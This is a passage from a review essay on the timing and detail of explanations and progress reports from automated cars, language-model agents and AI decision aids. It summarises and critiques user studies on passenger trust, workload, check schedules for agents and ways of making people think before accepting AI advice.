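
Silence can worry a passenger even when the road is in full view, because the passenger can see the pedestrian but not whether the car has detected them. A car might slow down for some other reason, and one participant was unsure whether it had reacted to the right thing. Silence about the mild slowdown was more welcome because less was at stake and the passenger was busy with a video.

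Hamid and colleagues suggest separating acknowledgement from explanation. The car could briefly confirm that it has detected a pedestrian and leave out the details or give them later. Several participants proposed something similar, and one also wanted the option of a quieter setting. The idea is sensible, but the experiment did not test short acknowledgements.

People's trust in automated cars before the experiment strongly predicted which policy they favoured. The higher this trust, the more the selective policy improved their ratings of appropriateness (r = .79), trust (r = .72) and usefulness (r = .64). Prior trust did not significantly predict the policy's effect on ratings of interruption. Sceptical and trusting passengers apparently agreed that speech interrupted them, but the sceptical ones seemed more willing to accept this in return for evidence that the car was monitoring its surroundings.

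This division does not show in the averages. Assuming a linear relation between prior trust and the change in appropriateness, the published figures imply a turning point at a prior trust of about 2.8 out of 7. Passengers below that point would, on average, have considered the car that always spoke to be more appropriate. This is a rough estimate from 41 people, but it shows how the choice of policy can matter to individuals even when average trust is equal under both.

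The division may also explain participants' ratings after each set of rides. They rated the selective policy as much less disruptive (2.02 against 3.98), but their ratings of overall appropriateness, trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the policies.

The headset's eye tracker showed that when participants were watching the road, their pupils widened more if the car stayed silent than if it spoke. Hamid and colleagues take this as a sign that passengers were still responding to events. But pupils also widen with mental effort, so passengers may have been working harder to check what the car was doing.

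The experiment cannot show that the researchers chose the best response to each event, because the selective policy treated each one in only one way. Nobody heard a delayed message about the work zone, for example. The researchers also fixed the policy in advance, whereas a real car would have to estimate how important an event is and what the passenger is doing, and would sometimes get both wrong. The participants were aged 19 to 30 and had little experience of automated cars, so older passengers or people who ride in them every day might want something different.

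### Risky moments on real roads

*What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023) used real cars on the road instead of a simulator. Computer images added to the passengers' view showed what the car had perceived, what it was paying attention to, or both. The images appeared either constantly or only in risky situations.

A display of what the car had perceived improved passengers' ratings of trust, safety and usability, as well as their awareness of the situation, without adding to their mental burden. It did this even though it gave no reasons for the car's actions. This fits the wish for confirmation in the virtual reality experiment. A passenger who sees that the car has detected a cyclist may not need to hear why it is slowing down. Passengers can also look away from a display, which is an advantage over speech.

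Kim and colleagues also found that an estimate of traffic risk could be used to decide when to show explanations, particularly when passengers felt overwhelmed with information. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) summarises the result more strongly, saying that passengers prefer explanations in critical situations to constant ones. The first, narrower reading is safer because a constant display may suit passengers who are not overwhelmed.

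*To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020) also asked people to rate driving videos to find out when passengers need an explanation. According to Atakishiyev and colleagues, people particularly wanted explanations in emergencies and near-crashes. But ratings of the same situation varied so much that the study's researchers found it hard to state a general level of need. They also worried that too many explanations would annoy passengers into switching the feature off, leaving them without explanations in an emergency.

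Critical events are hard to explain before the car acts. A car can announce a change of route seven seconds ahead because it has planned the change, but it can't give that much notice when it brakes for a child who has just run into the road. In such cases, the practical options are a display that is already visible, a very short message during the event, or an explanation afterwards. Evidence from planned manoeuvres is little help in deciding which of these is best.

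### When detail exposes the car's mistakes

When an automated car tells passengers what it has detected, they can also learn when it has detected the wrong thing. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A Transparency Paradox?* with 39 people aged 18 to 59, who took three virtual-reality rides of about four minutes. The car announced what was ahead of it and why it was stopping, moving or changing lanes.

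In one ride, the announcements were vague. The car called every traffic light a "traffic sign", every pedestrian a "road user", and everything from a bicycle to a lorry a "vehicle". This wording hid many errors, because a car that mistakes a motorcycle for a bicycle still calls it a vehicle. In the other two rides, the car named things specifically, so passengers could hear its mistakes. In one of these rides, 1 of 22 announcements was wrong, for example calling a car a van. In the other, 12 of 24 were wrong, such as taking a pedestrian for a cyclist or describing a green traffic light as switched off. By design, none of the errors affected the driving, which was safe and lawful throughout.

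| Ride | Perceived safety (1–7) | Anxiety (1–7) | Wish to take over (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague announcements | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, 12 of 24 wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

Specific announcements with only one error were about as reassuring as vague ones. When they contained many errors, passengers were significantly more anxious than in either of the other rides, and they felt less safe than in the specific ride with one error. Some passengers found the vague wording confusing, and one wanted to hear whether the traffic light was red or green. Another thought the car seemed to understand its surroundings better when it used general words, because what it said was correct.

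The effect on passengers' wish to take over is less certain. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2023), an earlier report on the vague ride and the specific ride with one error, concluded that specific explanations increased this wish. The later analysis covers all three rides, corrects for the larger number of comparisons, and reports a significant difference only between the vague ride and the ride with many errors. In both reports, the wish to take over was higher on average with specific announcements, but the evidence that detail alone increases it is weak.

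Omeiza and colleagues call the increase in anxiety a transparency paradox, because openness is desirable but beyond some point makes passengers more anxious. There is a reasonable case for sparing passengers this anxiety, since the errors were harmless and a passenger at Level 4 cannot correct them. Engineers and remote operators could still receive the detailed explanations.

One objection to vague announcements is that they keep passengers calm however good or bad the car is. A car that says only "vehicle" would sound just as confident if it had misidentified half the vehicles on the road. A passenger who hears the car describe a green light as switched off learns that it misread the light, even if it drove correctly this time. Whether that knowledge is worth the anxiety depends on what the passenger can do with it. It matters more to someone who may have to take the wheel, or who is deciding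 whether to use the service again, than to someone halfway through a ride with no controls.

A larger experiment confirms that wrong explanations damage people's opinion of a car that drives well. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) showed 232 people short videos of simulated drives. Each participant saw nine situations three times, with identical driving but different explanations. For instance, when the car braked for a pedestrian, one explanation was accurate, another wrongly gave a cyclist as the reason, and a third also got the action wrong, describing it as merging right.

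Confidence in the car's driving, on a scale from 0 to 10, fell from 5.16 with accurate explanations to 3.68 when the car gave a wrong reason and 2.84 when it misstated both the reason and its action. The share of answers in which people would rely on the car fell from about 37% to 24% and then 16%. Errors had a larger effect when the wrongly announced action would have caused an accident.

These participants could compare each explanation with the road. That may be why they reacted so strongly, while people who judged job applicants with the help of an algorithm's charts stayed closer to its inaccurate scores. But they also saw the same drive with right and wrong explanations, which made the contrast unusually obvious. The experiment had no version without an explanation, so it cannot show how often a car's explanations would have to be wrong before silence was better.

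More detail can also change trust without improving what people know. Avetisyan and colleagues tested this online with 340 drivers, who had an average age of 39 and were older than most of the simulator participants. Some drivers received no explanation. The others received one of three types. The first gave only what the car had detected ("Running pedestrian detected"), the second added how the car understood the situation (the pedestrian intends to cross), and the third also added what might happen next ("90% risk of hitting a pedestrian"). Trust was highest with the second type, although its text-only version also increased workload.

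All three amounts of explanation improved people's answers to questions about the traffic situation compared with no explanation, but they did not differ significantly from one another. The extra layers therefore had a clearer effect on how people felt about the car than on what they knew about the road. Trust may have fallen at the highest level partly because a 90% risk of hitting someone is alarming, and not only because the explanation was longer.

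For drivers who must still respond to hazards, extra information could have a more serious effect than lower trust. In *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, Manhua Wang tested 39 drivers in a simulator. They preferred more information, but the results suggest that it may have slowed their response to road hazards.

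## Progress reports from an assistant carrying out a long task

An automated car mostly explains actions that last a few seconds, but a language-model agent can keep its user waiting for a minute or more. Such an agent is a program that plans a task and carries it out in steps, using tools such as a contact list or a web browser. It can stay silent until it finishes, or it can send progress reports, which are messages about planned steps or partial results, while it works. Some progress reports explain why the agent is taking a step, while others only describe what it is doing.

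### A request for a charging stop

Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026), in *What Are You Doing?*, compared silence with progress reports. They recruited 45 people aged 18 to 64 from an automotive company and sat them in a full-size car mock-up with a voice assistant. In one task, the user asks to be taken to a Mr Bergheim, who has emailed his address. The assistant should add a fast-charging stop if the battery will fall below 10% on the way. This is what the user hears:

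| Time | With progress reports | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | A request for a moment's patience | Silence |
| 10 s | Lukas Bergheim is in the contacts | Silence |
| 15 s | An email contains his address | Silence |
| 20 s | The assistant is checking the battery | Silence |
| 25 s | The battery will drop below 10%, so the assistant is looking for a charger | Silence |
| 30 s | The route now includes a charging stop with a short detour | Silence |
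| 33 s | | The full answer begins, with all of these details |
| 35 s | A short summary of the route begins | |
| 45 s | The summary ends | The full answer ends |

Both versions began with a click and a note on the display that the assistant was planning, and both finished at the same time. Only the message at 25 seconds gave a reason for the assistant's next step.

Each participant completed eight tasks, one for every combination of three conditions with two options each. The assistant either gave progress reports or stayed silent. The task took either 45 seconds and six steps, like the charging stop, or 26 seconds and three steps, like finding a McDonald's on the way to work. The participant either just sat in the car or also "drove" by clicking a mouse to keep a drifting car in its lane on a screen.

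Participants rated the assistant's speed after every task, their workload and experience after every two tasks, and their trust after all four tasks with each version. Progress reports improved all four ratings:

| Outcome | dz published by Kirmayr and colleagues | dz calculated from their t-statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived speed | 1.01 | 1.14 |
| User experience | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Trust | 0.38 | 0.31 |
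| Task load | −0.26 | −0.33 |

The two columns differ because a dz should equal the t-statistic divided by the square root of the number of participants, and the published values do not. The researchers may have divided by a different standard deviation. Either way, the effect on perceived speed is large, and the effects on trust and workload are fairly small. Perceived speed rose by about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale and trust by about 0.3, while workload fell by about 4 points out of 100.

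Progress reports made the 45-second task seem faster (4.97) than the 26-second task without them (4.10). The benefits did not clearly depend on whether participants were driving.

### Why more messages could lower workload

Kirmayr and colleagues expected progress reports to increase workload, because the driver has to listen to seven messages instead of one. But workload fell, and they suggest this was because the reports split the same information into smaller pieces. Several participants agreed, and one called the long final answer a "complete dump" that was harder to absorb.

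The workload ratings suggest a simpler reason, that participants were less frustrated. Workload also included mental demand and time pressure, but neither fell significantly. Silence may be frustrating because a driver who hears nothing for half a minute can't tell whether the assistant has understood the request or has stopped working.

The experiment didn't measure how well participants kept the car in its lane. Drivers can feel less burdened and still react more slowly, and Manhua Wang's simulator study suggested that extra information may slow their responses to hazards. So the small drop in workload isn't evidence that progress reports are safe on the road.

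The experiment also had no version in which the assistant said only that it was still working, so it can't show whether the content of the reports mattered. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025) tested something similar. In virtual reality, 54 people talked to nine characters, such as a shop clerk and a hotel receptionist, who replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. Some characters filled the pause with a thinking gesture and a phrase such as "Hmm, let's see", and others with a loading icon and a sound.

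At the two longer delays, the gesture and phrase made the reply seem quicker, but they did not significantly improve the character's perceived competence or people's willingness to talk to it again. The loading icon had no significant benefit. Part of the gain in perceived speed in the car may therefore have come just from hearing a voice. The gains in trust and user experience more likely depended on what the voice said, though the character's pauses were far shorter than the waits in the car.

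### An assistant that made no mistakes

The assistant in the car never made a mistake during the experiment. Participants read each request aloud from a screen, and the prototype played a fixed sequence of replies. The researchers had taken the timings from a working assistant, but no language model was choosing contacts or chargers. They told participants that the study was about how the assistant delivered its messages, not how well it performed.

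The rise in trust doesn't show whether people would rely on the assistant appropriately, because both versions were equally reliable and participants never had to decide whether to accept a result. Trusting a faultless assistant slightly more does no harm, but the same confident reports might also raise trust in an assistant that often picks the wrong address. Participants rated the reporting assistant higher for detecting and handling risks, although nothing had gone wrong in any task. This was the largest effect among the three parts of the user-experience score (dz = 0.60).

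Progress reports could also help people catch mistakes. Suppose the driver knows two Bergheims and the assistant chooses the wrong one. With reports, the driver hears the name after 10 seconds and can interrupt. Without them, the driver hears it after 33 seconds, just before navigation starts. The mistake might lower the driver's trust, as hearing a car give wrong reasons for its driving lowered people's confidence in it, and that would be justified. An experiment could plant errors and count how many wrong routes people stop with and without reports.

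### Much detail at first, less later

After the tasks, Kirmayr and colleagues interviewed all 45 participants about how much the assistant should say. Participants wanted a lot of detail at first and less as the assistant proved reliable. One said, "With more trust, it can say less". Participants also thought it could be briefer about repeated complex tasks.

They wanted more detail again when a request was new or ambiguous, or when a mistake would be costly. They saw steps involving contacts and emails as risky, and most wanted to check them before the assistant went ahead. Many preferred the assistant to choose a fast-food stop without discussion. They disagreed about whether it should be quieter when music was playing or passengers were present, and many asked for a way to mute it.

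These are predictions from people who had spent about an hour with the assistant, and nobody tested whether they would be happier with a version that gradually reported less over several months. An assistant that reports less after getting 50 tasks right would also give the user less chance to notice an error in the 51st. The detail is supposed to return when the assistant becomes unreliable, but the user or the assistant has to detect that first. The assistant may not, because language models' estimates of their own confidence are poorly calibrated, as the researchers point out.

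The stakes of an action are easier to judge than the chance of an error. A car's assistant can perform only a limited set of actions, so its designers can decide in advance that sending an email always requires a report and choosing a restaurant does not. This rule follows the participants' wishes and doesn't rely on the assistant to detect its own errors.

Kirmayr and colleagues limit their advice to tasks that take between several seconds and a minute. Reports every five seconds would be exhausting during a half-hour research task, so on longer tasks the assistant needs some way to decide which moments are worth the user's attention.

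### How often an agent should stop for a check

A user can ignore a progress report. An agent can also stop and ask the user to confirm that its work so far is correct, which interrupts both of them but gives the user a definite moment to catch an error. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied how often an agent should ask for this confirmation.

In an initial study, eight people supervised commercial agents on tasks such as booking a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked checking the work only at the end. One of the agents let users take control whenever they wanted, but six participants said this left them unsure when to look, which limits how useful on-demand control can be.

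When the final result was wrong, participants usually reviewed the agent's steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake. They told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything from that step on. Zhou and colleagues built a model to find which checks minimise the expected time for this whole process. Extra checks take time even when nothing is wrong, but with fewer checks an early mistake can spoil more work.

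In a simplified version, every step has the same error rate e. A check takes C seconds, inspecting a step takes D seconds and redoing one takes R seconds. If the agent has completed n steps since the last check, the probability that the first mistake was at step m is

P(m) = (1 − e)^(m − 1) × e

and the expected cost of the stretch is

C + the sum, for m from 1 to n, of P(m) × [m × D + (n − m + 1) × R]

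Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 3 of an eight-step task, inspecting a step takes 3 seconds, and redoing one takes 20. If the user checks only at the end, they inspect three steps and the agent redoes six, which takes 129 seconds. If they check after step 4, they still inspect three steps but the agent redoes only two, which takes 49 seconds.

But the agent may not make a mistake at all. The next table gives the expected time for checks and repairs if each check takes 10 seconds and the agent makes no further mistakes in the steps it redoes:

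| Error rate per step | Time to redo a step | One check at the end | Checks after steps 4 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 s | 74 s | 61 s |
| 2% | 20 s | 26 s | 29 s |
| 2% | 60 s | 53 s | 45 s |

The extra check saves time at a 10% error rate but wastes time at a 2% error rate, unless each step takes a minute to redo. The full model gives every step its own error rate and times, and it allows for new mistakes in redone steps. It works backwards from the last step to find the best places for checks, and it puts more of them in the parts of a task where the agent is unreliable.

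Zhou and colleagues then tested the model's schedule on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with checks during the task and once with a single check at the end. Of the 48, 39 (81%) preferred the checks during the task, seven (15%) preferred one check at the end and two had no preference. Most (77%) disagreed that the extra checks had disrupted their work.

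The checks also cut the average task time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds. They cut it by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early and by only 2% when the mistake came in the middle, but they lengthened it by 4.5% when the mistake came late. Each check took 38% less time on average than a single check at the end, because people had to review only the latest steps.

However, the comparison favours extra checks because all of these paired runs contained a mistake. Each participant also had one run without a mistake, but there was no matching run under the other schedule to compare it with. At the error rates the researchers assumed, the agent would have completed about a third of tasks without a mistake, and an extra check in those tasks could only have added time. Participants also had good reason to want more checks, because they had just seen the agent fail in six of seven runs.

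The researchers took these error rates from their own trial runs of agents. The rates are consistent with benchmarks in which agents completed only about 30% of multi-step tasks, but the best agents now do much better. The model schedules fewer checks for more accurate agents. In a simulated 16-step task, it schedules a check after nearly every step if the agent gets at most 70% of steps right, but only one, at the end, if the agent gets 99% right.

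A more serious limitation is that the model accounts only for lost time. An agent that almost never errs may still send a private document to the wrong person, and redoing the step won't undo the damage. Zhou and colleagues suggest exploring mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. This matches what people in the car wanted for emails.

People were less reliable at judging where checks are needed. Many participants considered shopping trivial and expected few checks, but agents often fail at it, and participants were frustrated when the agent did. An agent that followed their wishes would therefore have asked for too few checks.

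### What people make of a wait

Perceived speed is worth improving only if people mind waiting, and the evidence on this is mixed. In a virtual reality experiment by Maslych and colleagues, people preferred fast replies. Participants' favorite character had replied after 1.5 seconds in 31 of 54 cases, and their least favorite had replied after 6.5 seconds in 33 cases. The researchers varied which characters were slow, so the characters' personalities are unlikely to explain this preference.

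Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, found an advantage for slower replies. They had 240 people use a chat assistant for written tasks such as inventing a slogan or advising a colleague. Each participant always waited either 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of a reply. GPT-4o wrote all the replies, and the system delayed them for the slower groups.

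People who waited 2 seconds rated the replies as less thoughtful (5.76 out of 7) than people who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11). The 2-second group also rated the replies as less useful than the 9-second group did. Neither trust nor the number of prompts people wrote differed significantly between the groups. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, and 14% suspected a technical problem.

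The two results are compatible. Participants in virtual reality spoke with the characters, and a pause of several seconds is awkward in a spoken conversation. They could also compare fast and slow replies. The chat users were working on a text, experienced only one speed, and judged the quality of the replies rather than which speed they preferred.

The delay made the replies seem more thoughtful but did not improve them. A real wait can mean that a model is doing more work, but users can't tell from the wait alone. Progress reports may create a similar illusion. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which visible signs of computation made people think more highly of a result, regardless of its quality. Users can check a report that names the contact the assistant found, whereas one that only describes hard work mainly influences their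 opinion of the result.

Pu and colleagues studied waits of a few minutes or less while agents build a web page or generate a video. They interviewed 12 people at a technology company who used agents daily. Ten often watched the agent work. They sometimes caught a mistake, but watching tended to feel like wasted time, and they found the agent's running log of its reasoning hard to follow. Eleven switched to other work and could get absorbed in it for longer than they intended. They couldn't plan around the wait because they didn't know how long it would be; one said the agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour".

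The interviewees wanted support that stayed in the background until they chose to use it. The researchers therefore built a second chat beside the main one, with access to the agent's work so far. It lists choices the agent has made that the user never specified, such as the formula a party-planning program uses to calculate how many dishes guests should bring. It also suggests ideas to explore. A user can open an item, ask about it or ignore it.

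Sixteen other people tried the agents with and without the side chat, typically waiting about 75 seconds. They spent 35% of the waiting time in other browser tabs without the side chat and 13% with it. With the side chat, they felt more involved in the agent's work, and the list helped them notice gaps in their own instructions. But they also felt their workload was higher, partly because they had to work out how the suggestions related to the main task.

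In the car, by contrast, workload fell. The car's reports were short, scripted and required no response, while the side chat gave people decisions to think about. Some of that effort was worthwhile, because a user who spots an unwanted choice can correct it in the next instruction. Suggestions about steps too far ahead were less welcome. A progress report that lowers workload is therefore not always better, particularly when the user should be checking something.

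### Whether models can choose the right moment

An assistant that adapts its reports to the user must decide when to speak. *FLUID* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed recordings of instructors who guided learners through a task while watching through the learner's camera. The instructors said nothing after 69.6% of completed steps when learners had seen the recipe beforehand and worked at their own pace, but after only 21.9% when learners depended on the instructor for each step. A finished step alone is therefore a poor signal to send a message, because the need for one depends on what the other person already knows.

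*When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark that tests how well language models time their contributions to a group chat, not explanations or progress reports. In groups of two to four, 89 people planned a trip or event or discussed research. They then wrote factual messages that would have helped, for example about hotel prices. For each message, they marked the ideal point in the conversation and a wider acceptable window, or said that it should not appear at all.

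The researchers gave 15 models, some in several configurations, these ready-made messages and asked only when to post them. In the most realistic test, a model saw the conversation one turn at a time and could not take back a decision to post:

| Who chose the moment | Matched someone's ideal point | Fell in someone's window | Came before every window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, turn by turn | 19.0% | 50.5% | 46.4% |
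| People from outside the group, turn by turn | 23.7% | 53.7% | 39.7% |
| Models, with the whole conversation | 57.8% | 92.7% | Almost none |

When models were given the whole conversation, they nearly always chose an acceptable place to post. When they were given only the conversation so far, they posted too early almost half the time and too late only 1% of the time. Wang and colleagues examined the reasoning that 13 of the models wrote before posting. In 92.8% of cases, the reasoning was that the message was relevant to the current turn. Waiting was considered in only 0.14%.

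The task is hard for people too. Outsiders did only slightly better than the average model, and the best model matched an ideal point more often (32.8%) than they did. The rules also make early posts more likely, because a premature "yes" at any turn is final. A model with a 2% chance of posting too soon at each of 25 turns would do so in about 40% of conversations.

An agent reporting on its own work has an advantage over a model in a group chat, because it has a plan and can often predict when the next result will arrive. But it can't predict when the driver will reach a difficult junction or the passenger will finish a phone call. A model that speaks as soon as it has relevant information would probably interrupt them, although the benchmark did not test this.

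## When to explain AI advice on a screen

Advice on a screen usually stays there until the user acts on it, so designers have more freedom over when to explain it than they do with advice given in a moving car. They can put the explanation before the AI's output, after it, or both. They can also hold back the output and the explanation until users have formed their own judgement.

### Before the output, after it, or both

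*When to Explain?* (Chen, Liao and Sundar, 2024) compared explanations given before, after, and both before and after in an experiment with 303 people, using one AI that showed bias and one that didn't. Participants rated their understanding of the system, their satisfaction with the interface, and how well calibrated their trust was, meaning whether they trusted the system about as much as it deserved.

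Explanations seemed most valuable beforehand when the AI was biased, but worked better afterwards when it was unbiased. Explaining at both times tended to raise people's ratings of how well they calibrated their trust, whether or not the AI was biased, although the repetition was a drawback.

One possible reason is that an early explanation gives people something to check the output against. Suppose a bank tells a loan officer that its model learned mostly from applicants over 40. An officer who knows this from the start can watch for harsh scores for younger applicants, rather than having to go back over scores they have already accepted. If the scores are fair, there is no bias to catch, and a later explanation has the advantage of referring to a result the officer has seen.

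Designers can't easily time explanations according to whether the model is biased, because a bank that knows its model is biased should fix it. The result for both explanations is therefore the most useful in practice. But it is based on how well calibrated people felt, not on how often they accepted correct and incorrect outputs.

### Three ways to make people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos argue in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that people rarely examine each explanation, because doing so takes effort. Instead, people form a general impression of how competent the AI is, and merely seeing an explanation can improve that impression. As a remedy, the paper tests cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick judgements and make people reason. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces these to medicine and aviation, where they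 include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals. For each one, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to remove and offered four replacements, with figures for the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour. It identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. In the rest, it suggested replacing an ingredient that contained little carbohydrate.

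Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation at once, with or without a warning when the AI was uncertain. Others used one of three designs intended to make them think first:

- **On request:** the advice appeared only if the participant clicked a button.
- **After one's own answer:** participants answered alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- **Forced wait:** a message that the AI was processing the image stayed up for 30 seconds before the advice appeared.

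There was also a version without AI. Each person used two versions, with 12 scored meals in each.

| Outcome | No AI | Advice at once | Think-first designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | | 64% | 48% |
| Also chose the best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
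| Also chose the best replacement, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Wrong advice made people much less accurate. People without AI found the right ingredient in about half of the meals that the AI got wrong, but people who saw its advice at once did so in only 8%. The think-first designs recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

The think-first designs did not improve results across all meals. A quarter of the meals came with wrong advice, so the averages imply that people found the right ingredient in about 72% of the meals with correct advice when they saw the advice at once, and in about 67% with the think-first designs. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) also point out in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that these designs reduced reliance on correct predictions.

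The three designs (a button, a first answer and a wait) did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show which works best.

The results only partly support Buçinca and colleagues' conclusion that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most. People rated the think-first designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), but the differences in trust (3.72 against 3.91) and in willingness to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78) were not significant. The conclusion rests mainly on correlations showing that people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust and like the system less. But people who notice an AI's mistakes have good reason to trust it less, whatever the design.

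The researchers also split participants by need for cognition, or how much someone enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, the think-first designs raised the share of right ingredients by similar amounts in both groups, from 8% to 29% in the half with the higher need for cognition and from 9% to 26% in the other half. Only the first group also improved significantly at choosing the best replacement (from 2% to 11%, compared with 3% to 6% in the second). Buçinca and colleagues warn that such designs could widen the gap between the two groups. This is possible, but a significant result in only one group doesn't prove that the groups benefit differently.

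People who enjoy mental effort trusted and liked the think-first designs significantly less than immediate advice, while others rated the two about the same.

### What later experiments found

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested similar designs in three preregistered experiments, whose plans they published in advance. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with advice from a real face-recognition model that was right for 92.5% of the pairs.

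In one experiment, 80 people either saw the model's verdict automatically or had to press a key to see it. Their overall accuracy did not differ. Given the choice, they asked for the verdict on only 26.5% of pairs. They followed it more often when they had asked for it than when it appeared automatically, so requesting advice apparently did not make them more critical of it. Not asking helped them avoid errors when the model was wrong, but they also missed correct answers when it was right.

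Another 77 people always saw the verdict and could ask for a score showing how similar the faces were. They asked for it on 12.6% of pairs and were then less likely to follow the verdict. Kokje and colleagues infer that people ask for advice when they are unsure and for the score when they doubt the advice. They also cite an experiment by Papenkordt (2024) in which people who asked for explanations relied on the AI more. The results may differ because a similarity score gives no reasons.

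In the last experiment, 86 people answered first and saw the model's verdict only if it contradicted them. They changed their answer in 43.6% of these disagreements. Based on the published figures, they switched about 59% of the time when the model was right and 16% when it was wrong, so they were fairly good at telling correct verdicts from incorrect ones. Their final accuracy was 93.2%, compared with about 92.3% when the verdict appeared at once, but the difference was not significant.

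This design doesn't catch mistakes that a person shares with the model, because no disagreement appears. When these cases are included, final answers matched a wrong verdict on 2.8% of all pairs, compared with 2.1% when the verdict appeared immediately. Each person judged only three pairs with wrong verdicts under each design, so the error figures are uncertain.

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance but also lead people to ignore more correct advice. Their last experiment fits this only partly, because final answers contradicted a correct verdict less often with delayed advice (4.0% of pairs) than with immediate advice (5.6%).

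De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, left out part of the explanation instead of delaying it, so that users had to work out the rest. They tested this on 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on incorrect suggestions.

None of these experiments repeated the meal task exactly, so they test the general idea more than the original result. Collins complains in *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* that many experiments in the field are too small and that fewer than 10% of the papers Collins has read have open data. Zhang, Tong and colleagues ask in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* whether long series of tasks make participants complacent. This may matter here because people in the face experiments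 judged 120 or 160 pairs, whereas a doctor may consult an AI only a few times a day.

### How long people look at an explanation

Delaying an explanation is of little use if people don't read it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, set out to compare ways of presenting explanations but found that many participants had hardly looked at them, so they explored the data for reasons. Because they chose their questions after seeing the data, their analysis can suggest reasons but can't confirm them.

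The analysis covers 283 people who each predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. For each student, they saw grades, family background and finances, made a first prediction, saw the AI's suggestion and made a final prediction. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Some participants received no explanation. The others saw which facts had mattered most to the AI's suggestion, through a bar chart, written text or coloured highlighting in the student's data.

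In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation. The time depended on the form of the explanation, and so did the odds that people would switch to the AI's answer when it disagreed with theirs:

| Form | Time, compared with no explanation | Odds of switching, compared with no explanation (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | 1.9 times | 1.5 times (0.6 to 3.4) |
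| Bar chart | 3.2 times | 4.9 times (1.2 to 20.7) |
| Text | 4.0 times | 6.5 times (2.0 to 21.7) |

More time doesn't necessarily mean closer attention, since text takes longer to read than coloured cells. The intervals for switching are also very wide. The bar charts and texts came from a second round of the study with a different AI model, which may account for some of the difference.

People spent about half as long (54%) on the suggestion when the AI agreed with their first choice. The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation, telling readers to choose the incorrect option. It appeared in an easy case where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, and 87% of participants missed it. Their accuracy was about the same as in an earlier laboratory study, so they were still taking the task seriously. They apparently saw no reason to read an explanation for an answer they already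 believed.

When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. They switched 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong, so they were much worse at telling good advice from bad than the people who matched faces. Text was especially persuasive for people without experience of AI. They switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, which suggests that the text convinced them almost regardless of whether the AI was right.

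People who took longer over their first choice were less likely to change it. Spillner and colleagues report that the likelihood of switching fell by 18% for each doubling of the time, but this figure refers to the odds. If they used natural logarithms, as is usual, the odds fell by about 13% per doubling. Either way, the effect is modest. Someone with a 43% chance of switching would have about a 38% to 40% chance after taking twice as long.

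The researchers suggest that people become attached to a choice they have thought about. Their accuracy figures fit this idea, because people who took longer over their first choice were harder to persuade but weren't right more often. First choices were right about 65% of the time whether people took two seconds or more than 20.

### Convenience or independent thought

One reason to show advice and explanations at once is to save time. A 30-second wait before every suggestion would be intolerable in a program that someone uses all day. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes the view that doctors and lawyers may accept such friction because their decisions matter, but that consumers usually abandon demanding systems, even ones that improve their decisions.

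Immediate advice can also lead to better decisions if the AI is good enough. In the meal experiment, the think-first designs gained 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right. If those two effects stayed the same for an AI with accuracy a, the overall change would be

19 × (1 − a) − 5 × a

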